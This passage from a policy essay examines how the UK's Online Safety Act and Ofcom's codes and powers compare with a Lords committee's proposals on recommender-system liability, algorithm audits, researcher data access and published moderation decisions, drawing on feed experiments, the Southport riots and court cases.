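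Facebook's argument also suited the company, since a platform can document an impressive process that achieves little. Ofcom could guard against this by using the cycle of measurement Woods and Perrin had proposed to hold platforms to results, without treating every missed post as an offence.

### The evidence that recommendation does harm

The committee asked whether platforms cause polarisation and concluded that the evidence was "far from strong enough to support effective regulation in this area". It was sceptical of the filter bubble theory, which holds that algorithms show each user only one kind of content. The government had endorsed the theory in its White Paper. Helen Margetts, a professor at Oxford, told the committee that research suggested the problem had been exaggerated and that most social media users saw a wider variety of news sources than non-users. The evidence that did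 exist for filter bubbles concerned older people and parts of the American right.

Witnesses disagreed about whether platforms work as "outrage factories". Vaccari said the biggest outrage factory in the United States was Fox News, which was also the most shared news source on Facebook. Cobbe and others blamed the platforms' need to keep users watching. The committee noted that advertisers did not want to appear beside such content, and concluded that spreading it was not in platforms' "ultimate business interest". That conclusion is hard to reconcile with its earlier argument that the business model produces the harm. Both could be true if platforms profit from outrage in the short term and lose by it later, but the committee did not make this argument.

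The liability proposal is still defensible after these admissions, but in a narrower form. It depends on a particular item being harmful and doing more harm when the platform shows it to more people, not on algorithms polarising whole countries. False claims about 5G fit that description, since people in Britain set fire to phone masts in the spring of 2020. Merely divisive content does not, because its harm is the polarisation that the committee could not demonstrate. The committee also could not say how much harm its proposal would prevent, since people spread false claims through private messages too.

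Experiments since then have given better evidence about feeds. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, recruited 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 US presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension reordered their feeds, moving posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility to the other party up for some people and down for others. Seeing fewer of these posts warmed people's feelings about the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing more cooled them by a similar amount. The effect is small, and the study measured feelings, not behaviour. But because the researchers randomly assigned people to different rankings, they could show that the ranking caused the difference, which the committee's witnesses could not.

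In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more and moved towards conservative positions on some issues, including the war in Ukraine. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it. Neither change significantly affected hostility between the parties.

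Both studies support the committee's belief that ranking matters, but they offer less support for liability for particular posts. Much of what shifted opinion on X was lawful political argument, and few people would want Ofcom to fine a platform for recommending that. An algorithm can also have a large effect through thousands of individually harmless posts. A duty to assess the whole system could address this cumulative effect, which liability for individual posts could not.

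Chronological feeds are not an obvious solution either. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports that Facebook and Instagram users who were switched to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election saw more content from untrustworthy sources, and that the change had no significant effect on polarisation.

### What the Act requires of recommender systems

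In October 2021, ministers still planned duties on content harmful to adults. According to a response published by UK Parliament, they said that platforms which allowed harmful misinformation should consider "not amplifying such content through recommendation algorithms". This was close to the committee's idea, but ministers said only that platforms should consider it. The suggestion was left out of the law when ministers dropped those duties.

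Under the Act, a platform assessing the risk of illegal content must take account of its algorithms and how easily, quickly and widely such content could spread. It must then take proportionate steps to reduce the risk. Ofcom can penalise a platform for an inadequate system, but the Act does not make the platform liable for each illegal post it recommends. Facebook and Twitter had asked for largely this kind of regulation.

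The rules are stricter for children. Ofcom's codes require services with recommender systems and a significant risk of harmful content to keep the most serious kinds, such as pornography and material encouraging suicide, out of children's feeds, and to give less prominence to some other kinds, including bullying and violent content. Much of this content is legal, so the Act regulates the reach of lawful material for children, as the committee wanted for everyone. But these rules apply however few people have seen a post, because the danger is to the individual child who sees it.

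Enforcing these rules has been difficult. In May 2026 Ofcom said that TikTok and YouTube had refused to make significant changes to the recommender systems behind children's feeds, and that it would supervise them more closely (Figueiredo, 2026, *TikTok, YouTube face extra scrutiny from UK's Ofcom over child safeguards brushoff*). Closer supervision is a mild response to a refusal. It reflects a weakness of regulating systems, because the regulator has to show what is wrong with the system before it can penalise anyone.

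For adults, Ofcom came closest to the committee's proposal in June 2025, when it proposed that platforms keep suspected illegal content out of recommendations until moderators had reviewed it. According to WiredGov's *Ofcom sets out additional safety measures under the OSA regime*, Ofcom was concerned that illegal content can spread rapidly during events such as violent unrest and that recommender systems may amplify it. The proposal has the advantage Cobbe described, because a post can stay up while the platform decides whether it is illegal.

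On 16 November 2026 Ian Murray, the minister for online safety, laid amendments to four codes before Parliament, along with a new code on technology for detecting illegal content. In *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (2026), Murray said the changes recommend action to remove illegal content from "children's recommender feeds". If the measure goes no further than that, platforms could keep recommending suspected illegal posts to adults while the posts await review. Either House could still reject the amendments in early December.

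In July 2026 Ofcom published a draft code for Category 1 services that would let adults exclude or blur certain kinds of legal content in their feeds, according to LexBlog's *UK online safety update* (2026). Those kinds do not include misinformation, and the tools help only people who choose to use them.

### One false claim under both systems

Khan had 1.3 million Instagram followers when he posted material linking 5G to COVID-19. Under the committee's proposal, his following would probably have been enough to make Instagram responsible for the post, even if few people had shared it. Instagram would have had to check the post and stop recommending it, or Ofcom could have fined the company. If someone with ten followers had posted the same material and only those ten people had seen it, Instagram would not have had to act.

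The proposal has a gap between these two cases. If 1,300 people, each with 1,000 followers, post the claim, they can also reach 1.3 million people, but none of them has a large audience and no single post has to go viral. To catch this, Ofcom would have to count views of the claim across all the posts that repeat it. The platform would then have to recognise the same claim in different words, and distinguish people who believe it from people who are mocking or correcting it.

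Under the Act, audience size makes little difference to how either post is treated. The claim is not illegal unless the person who posts it knows it is false and intends to cause harm, and nothing suggests that Khan did. The Commons committee's 2025 report records that Ofcom told MPs the false communications offence "will not be easy for a company to identify". Instagram could therefore recommend both posts to adults without breaching its duties on illegal content. A ban in Instagram's own terms would help only while Instagram kept it.

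If the post had instead threatened to attack phone engineers, it could have been illegal content, which Instagram must take down once it knows about it, however many people have seen it. The committee's threshold was for lawful material, so it would not have affected this case. The Act deals better with threats than the committee's proposal would have, but less well with widely believed falsehoods, which most worried the committee in 2020.

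### The 2025 Commons report and the government's reply

After a 17-year-old murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport on 29 July 2024, people spread the false claim online that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker. Rioters then attacked mosques and targeted migrants. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee investigated and concluded in July 2025 that the Online Safety Act would have made little difference even if it had been fully in force. The committee attributed this to the decision to leave the amplification of legal but harmful content out of the Act.

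The Commons committee called social media companies "curators of content" rather than just platforms. This resembled the Puttnam committee's view of ranking as an editorial decision, but the MPs acknowledged that treating companies as publishers would have major consequences, and asked the government for its position. Most of their proposals concerned platforms' systems. They wanted the government to require platforms to assess the risks of legal but harmful content, with a focus on recommendation, and to give users a prominent button to erase the data behind their recommendations. They also wanted platforms to demote misleading content that could cause significant harm if fact-checkers had identified it or it cited unreliable sources.

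The demotion proposal was narrower than Puttnam's and did not require choosing a number of views. But somebody would have to decide which sources were unreliable, and the same MPs said that neither government nor private companies should be "arbiters of truth". Independent fact-checkers are a partial answer, but they are slow, and the false name given to the Southport killer spread within hours.

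The MPs also acknowledged that platforms had not given them detailed accounts of their algorithms and that researchers struggled to establish that recommendations caused harm. They asked for a large independent study, after which platforms would have to publish what they would do about any significant harm it found. Ofcom could fine platforms that failed to comply. This was more cautious than what Puttnam's committee had proposed, although the MPs did not make their demotion proposal wait for the study.

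In their replies of 17 October 2025, the government and Ofcom rejected new statutory duties on misinformation and algorithms and argued that existing powers were enough (MLex, *UK government, online regulator reject call for tougher rules for algorithms*, 2025). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee, called the government complacent and said it was only a matter of time before the riots were repeated (PoliticsHome, *There'll Be More Southport-Style Riots If Government Doesn't Tackle Misinformation, Committee Warns*). The government's position is hard to defend on lawful misinformation, because Ofcom cannot enforce a duty that the Act does not contain.

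Onwurah tried again in a letter to ministers dated 29 April 2026, which the committee published on 15 May. According to Beyond the Vote, she said the government had accepted almost all of the report's conclusions but almost none of its recommendations. She asked for legislation to treat social media companies as curators, and argued that missing data should not delay action on known harms.

Ministers have since done more to restrict children's access to social media than to regulate amplification. On 15 June 2026 they announced in DSIT's *Social media to be banned for under-16s in landmark government move* (2026) that they would stop social media platforms from offering services to under-16s. The ban is due to begin in May 2027, according to DCMS's *Childhood first* (2026). It will make Ofcom's rules on children's feeds less important on the services it covers, since the only children lawfully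 using them will be 16 or 17.

Ofcom also responded to the riots by publishing its decision on a *Crisis response protocol* in June 2026 (Ofcom, 2026), part of a package of measures it had proposed a year earlier. Ofcom can use its codes only to help platforms meet duties already in the Act, so neither the protocol nor the November amendments can require a platform to stop recommending a lawful falsehood to adults.

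## Algorithm audits, data access and published moderation decisions

The company that runs a recommender system holds nearly all the evidence Ofcom would need to prove that something is wrong with it. Puttnam's committee asked platforms to open themselves up in four ways:

| What the platform would open | Who would examine it | Who would see the results |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of changes to its recommender system | The platform itself | Ofcom and the Equality and Human Rights Commission, on request |
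| Its algorithms, training data and recommendations | Ofcom | Ofcom |
| Data on its content and users | Independent researchers | Everyone, once the research is published |
| Examples of its moderation decisions | Users and campaign groups | Everyone |

### Why Google's published criteria were not enough

Vint Cerf of Google told the committee that outsiders could already check Google's ranking. He said the company publishes its criteria for judging web pages, so researchers can test whether search results match those criteria. About 10,000 people rate sample pages using a 168-page document, and some pages get as many as nine ratings. Google trains a machine-learning system on those ratings and applies it to the billions of unrated pages.

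The committee objected that Google's document described Google Search and not YouTube. According to the House of Lords report, Google claimed to use the same criteria for both, but every example in the document came from Search. The document also grades pages from high to low quality, whereas YouTube decides only whether or not to recommend a "borderline" video. The committee took this as a strong sign that YouTube used a different document. That doesn't quite follow, since a company can turn a graded score into a yes-or-no decision by choosing a cut-off. But the cut-off would matter a great deal, and Google had not disclosed one. When the committee asked how YouTube identified borderline videos, Google pointed to its community guidelines, which did not explain it.

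Outside experiments could not supply the missing data either, because YouTube personalises its recommendations. Researchers could study what it recommended to someone with no viewing history, or to an invented user, but not to real people. At the time they disagreed about whether YouTube radicalised its viewers, but both sides agreed that the missing data limited every study.

Katie O'Donovan, who ran Google's public policy in the UK, gave a better reason for secrecy. In its early days Google published a paper on its search algorithm, and websites soon began paying to manipulate the results. Jennifer Cobbe, the Cambridge researcher, replied that platforms could show the details only to oversight bodies. A website owner can't exploit a ranking signal that only Ofcom has seen, and regulators routinely handle commercial secrets. This answers the objection to audits by Ofcom, but the public would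 still have to rely on a regulator whose evidence it can't check.

### Testing an algorithm for discrimination

The committee wanted a code of practice requiring platforms to audit every substantial change to their recommender systems. These audits would test how the change affected people with characteristics protected by the Equality Act 2010, which include age, disability, race, religion or belief, sex and sexual orientation. Ofcom would also carry out periodic audits, with access to the data used to train the systems and full information on what the systems were recommending.

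Cobbe explained that a system can be biased without anyone intending it. The training data may contain too few examples of some groups, or may reflect past inequality. The committee's main example was YouTube. LGBT+ creators were suing the company in the United States, claiming that it disproportionately removed advertising from their videos, which cost them income. The committee cited a study by Beurling, which found that YouTube removed advertising from videos that used words related to LGBT+ people, but not from otherwise identical videos without them. When the researchers replaced words such as "gay" and "lesbian" with words such as "happy", the video became acceptable for advertising again.

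The committee called the example disputed, and Google would not comment on an ongoing lawsuit. In January 2021 a federal court in California dismissed the creators' main claims, partly because YouTube is a private company and the US constitution's protection of free speech restrains only the government. The court did not test how the advertising system worked, so the lawsuit did not settle the facts.

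An audit could have tested directly whether the word "gay" in a title made YouTube more likely to remove advertising. Suppose an auditor makes 1,000 pairs of videos that differ only in whether the title says "gay" or "happy", and YouTube removes advertising from 300 of the "gay" versions and 100 of the "happy" ones. The word must be causing the gap. The committee repeated an informed guess that YouTube's examples of videos unsuitable for advertisers may have included a lot of LGBT+ material, such as sex education, so the system came to treat words like "gay" as a warning sign. Outsiders can run the paired test, but only someone with access to the training data can check this explanation, correct the data and run the test again.

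Even a gap of that size would not prove that YouTube had broken the law. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying the same rule to everyone when it puts a protected group at a disadvantage and the company cannot show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Keeping advertisements away from explicit videos is a legitimate aim, but YouTube would struggle to show that its rule was proportionate if better training data would protect advertisers just as well without costing LGBT+ creators their income. The committee could not tell which kind of discrimination was involved, if either. It suggested that platforms might already need to run such audits to comply with the Equality Act.

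The committee also thought that an audit would probably have prevented the discrimination the creators alleged. This is plausible for something as crude as the effect of a single word, although Cobbe had warned that removing all bias from a machine-learning system is exceptionally difficult and perhaps impossible. The recommendation's wording is a bigger problem, because the audits would cover "algorithmic recommending", and a decision to remove advertising is not a recommendation. The committee's best example would fall outside its proposal unless Ofcom interpreted the term broadly.

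Testing the effect on users is harder than testing videos, because the platform would have to know which of its users are gay, disabled or Muslim, and many people would rather it didn't know. Invented profiles avoid this problem. The Advertising Standards Authority was already building profiles that resembled children of different ages to see whether they received unsuitable advertisements. But such profiles may not behave like real users, a weakness that also limited the research on YouTube.

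The committee considered audits for political bias and saw "clear challenges". In the YouTube test, two identical videos should clearly get the same result, but there is no such baseline for politics. Facebook bans praise for white nationalism, and the committee did not want an audit to undo that, so somebody would have to decide which opinions deserved equal treatment, and do so for each country where the platform operates. An auditor could still swap party names in otherwise identical posts. But if one party's supporters posted more rule-breaking material, a platform that applied its rules evenly would demote them more often, and the auditor could not determine whether that was fair without judging the rules themselves.

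### What Ofcom can inspect under the Act

In the March 2022 debate on the committee's report, Lord Parkinson, the minister, told peers that Ofcom would be able to enter premises and to inspect, operate and sometimes seize documents and equipment. He said these powers "could also be used in relation to the operation of companies' algorithms" (Parallel Parliament).

Under section 100 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom can send a platform an "information notice" requiring any information it needs for its online safety work, as long as the demand is proportionate. The platform may have to produce information that does not exist yet, for example by running a test. With at least seven days' notice, Ofcom can also require the platform to let an authorised person remotely watch an algorithm or a test as it runs. Mondaq's *Ofcom issues final guidance on information gathering powers under Online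 Safety Act* suggests that Ofcom might use this to look at what platforms recommend to children. Under a separate power, when a coroner is investigating a child's death, Ofcom can ask what the child saw on a service and what part algorithms played in showing it.

Ofcom can also commission a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert whom the platform must help and pay. It can do this only to investigate a possible breach, or to understand the risk at a company that may commit one. It can question staff during an investigation. Schedule 12 gives it the powers of entry and inspection that Parkinson described, and the power to carry out audits. It is a crime to ignore an information notice, to give false information knowingly or recklessly, or to destroy evidence to keep it from Ofcom.

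Together these powers come close to what the committee wanted for Ofcom. The Act does not mention training data, but section 100 is broad enough to cover it when Ofcom needs the data for its online safety work. The main difference is that the committee wanted periodic audits, while the Act lets Ofcom decide whether to carry out any.

The Act does not require platforms to audit their algorithms for discrimination. When platforms assess the risks to children, they must consider harmful content that particularly affects people with a certain characteristic, but they need not consider whether a system treats one group's posts worse than another's. Ofcom would probably struggle to justify an information notice about advertising on LGBT+ videos, since none of the Act's safety duties deals with creators' income. The Equality Act still applies to platforms that serve people in Britain, but a creator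 who suspected discrimination would have to bring a claim without the platform's data.

One measure in Ofcom's code of practice on illegal content is the closest equivalent to the audits that the committee proposed platforms carry out. It applies to services that already test changes to their recommender systems on users and that have a medium or high risk of at least two listed kinds of illegal content. These services should collect safety data during the tests to find out whether a change would expose people to more illegal content. Cobbe had warned the committee that companies would need legal and regulatory incentives to test their algorithms for discrimination. The measure gives companies little reason to start any kind of testing, because it does not apply to services that make changes without testing them.

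### How Ofcom has used its powers

In September 2025 Jessica Zucker, a director at Ofcom, told MPs that the regulator could demand information about recommender systems and watch them in real time "should we need it", though she expected this to be complicated and challenging (Speaker's Conference, *Speakers Conference on the security of candidates, MPs and elections*, 2025). Her colleague Mark Bunting said that Ofcom had collected about 70 risk assessments from the services it considered most dangerous, but he still saw a big gap in how companies managed risk.

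Ofcom's most contested use of section 100 so far began in February 2026, when it sent notices to Meta, TikTok and X. It asked how many posts they had removed or made less visible and how many users had seen harmful content, according to The Straits Times' *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog* (2026). X called it the most burdensome request it had received from any regulator and said complying would cost millions of pounds. On 30 October the High Court dismissed the companies' challenge, rejecting their claim that the requests were disproportionate.

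The companies also argued that Ofcom was using section 100 to get around the Act's separate, more limited rules on published transparency reports. According to Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026), the judges disagreed because transparency reports exist to inform the public, whereas Ofcom wanted these figures for its own work and might not be allowed to publish them.

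The figures could show Ofcom that many people on a platform see harmful content, but not whether the recommender system recommended it. Ofcom would need something more like an audit to find that out, and there is no public sign that it has audited a recommender system. Its investigation of TikTok in July 2026 concentrated on age checks (ChinaTechNews.com's *TikTok’s child safety measures* (2026)). In October it began to investigate whether Meta had properly assessed the risks from illegal content and the risks to children (Ofcom's *Investigation into Meta’s compliance with illegal content risk assessment duties* (2026)). Those assessments must take account of algorithms, so the Meta investigation could still lead Ofcom to examine one.

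Ofcom may have looked at recommender systems privately, but the public has little means of finding out. The campaign group Clean Up the Internet feared that large platforms had influenced Ofcom's illegal content codes with arguments nobody else could challenge, so it asked for information about Ofcom's meetings with them. Ofcom refused and won the resulting legal case in March 2026, although the group said it would appeal (Figueiredo (2026), in *UK’s Ofcom wins legal challenge over secrecy surrounding meetings with Big Tech*). Cobbe's solution to gaming does not require this much secrecy, because Ofcom could publish the results of an audit, and even the company's arguments about it, without revealing the signals that people could exploit.

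### Data for independent researchers

Independent researchers could provide a check on both the platforms and Ofcom. But Alex Krasodomski-Jones of the think tank Demos told the committee that many of the tools he used to monitor platforms had stopped working over the previous five or six years. Facebook had given a dataset on shared links to a group of academics, but only selected researchers could use it. The company said data protection law limited what it could share, but it refused to publish its legal analysis. In some areas its commercial partners had more access than researchers did.

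The committee wanted Ofcom to be able to compel platforms to assist research in the public interest. Academics would propose projects through a publicly funded scheme, and Ofcom would help choose among them, so that companies could not select the questions. Platforms would have to give researchers at least the same access as commercial partners to their APIs, the interfaces through which software retrieves data. They would also help run surveys and experiments on users who had given informed consent. Researchers would analyse sensitive personal data under controlled conditions in "clean rooms", secure physical or virtual spaces set up by the platforms.

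Equal access under the API proposal would have done little for a university that couldn't afford commercial prices, and a platform could have complied by closing an API to everyone. These flaws became clear when X withdrew its free API for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking what spread on its services, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, 2026). Clean rooms and compelled research would have been more useful. Researchers have since found ways to work without a company's help, such as the browser extension that reordered feeds on X, but these methods depend on volunteers and reveal little about what other users see.

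The Act did not give researchers a right to data, but it required Ofcom to report on their access to it. Ofcom's report, *Researchers’ access to information from regulated services* (2025), was published in July 2025 and set out three options for ministers. Ministers could clarify what researchers may already do, create new duties on platforms enforced by a regulator, or put an independent intermediary between researchers and platforms. In one version the intermediary would pass on applications while platforms kept the data, and in another it would hold the data itself, according to MLex's *Platforms to provide researchers with better access to data under UK proposal* (2025).

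Parliament had by then passed the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which lets ministers make regulations requiring platforms to supply information for independent research into online safety. The regulations could set up an application process and provide for fees and fines, but they could not require a platform to break data protection law. The power came fully into force on 20 August 2025, but ministers do not have to use it. If they do, they must first consult Ofcom, platforms and researchers, and both Houses must then approve the first regulations.

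On 30 March 2026 Baroness Lloyd of Effra said for the government that it had not yet published a consultation, according to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026). That September a taskforce funded by Smart Data Research UK (2026) found that researchers still faced significant barriers, and policy discussions were continuing. Six years after the committee's report, British researchers have been promised access but have no working scheme. European Union rules already require the largest platforms to give data to vetted researchers in certain circumstances (RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules*).

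### Publishing moderation decisions

The committee's last proposal was for the public. Steven Crowder, a comedian with 3.8 million YouTube subscribers, had repeatedly directed racist and homophobic abuse at the journalist Carlos Maza. YouTube left the videos up because, it said, inciting hatred was not their primary purpose. Its published guidelines prohibited incitement but did not mention primary purpose until after the decision, so nobody could tell whether YouTube had changed its rule or only explained it. The academic Sarah Roberts told the committee about a study of people whose posts platforms had removed. Almost all of them believed that the platform was persecuting them for their politics. It is unlikely that they were all right, but unclear rules encourage that suspicion.

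The committee wanted each platform to publish a database of anonymised example decisions on impersonation, misinformation, hate speech and abuse. Mackenzie Common, an academic at the London School of Economics, had suggested treating such examples as precedents. If a new decision did not match them, the platform would have to explain it to the people affected and add a new example. Ofcom would be able to penalise a platform that ignored its own examples, and campaign groups could take questionable examples to the proposed ombudsman. The database would also give researchers an archive of removed content.

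Twitter replied that its rules already gave examples, such as wishing cancer on someone. The committee pointed out that no platform published examples of posts it would leave up. Without those, a user who sees an abusive post can't tell whether moderators approved it or never saw it. The committee also argued persuasively that publishing such examples was practical, because platforms already used sample decisions to train their moderators and algorithms.

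O'Donovan's worry about gaming applies here more than the committee acknowledged, because a troll could read the examples and write something the rules only just allow. But people need to know the rules that govern their own speech more than they need to know how a search engine weighs links, and lawmakers accept the same risk in criminal law. Anonymity is a harder problem because moderators often judge abuse by who is speaking to whom, and an example without those details may no longer explain the decision.

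The Act contains no such database. Its main tool for informing the public is the transparency report, which Ofcom can demand each year from Category 1 services and certain other large services, including search engines. Ofcom chooses the questions, which can cover how algorithms affect what people see. Platforms had published voluntary reports before, but Zucker told the Speaker's Conference that "no one is checking their homework". Ofcom will also publish its own report on what the companies disclose. It first needed a register of the services covered, which it published on 10 July 2026, a year later than planned (Inforrm's *Law and media round up 13 July 2026* (2026)).

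These reports could show the public how often a platform's moderators make mistakes, which a collection of examples could not. But they will mostly contain totals and general descriptions. A user might learn that a platform removed two million posts for hate speech last year and still not know whether it would allow the abuse that Crowder directed at Maza.
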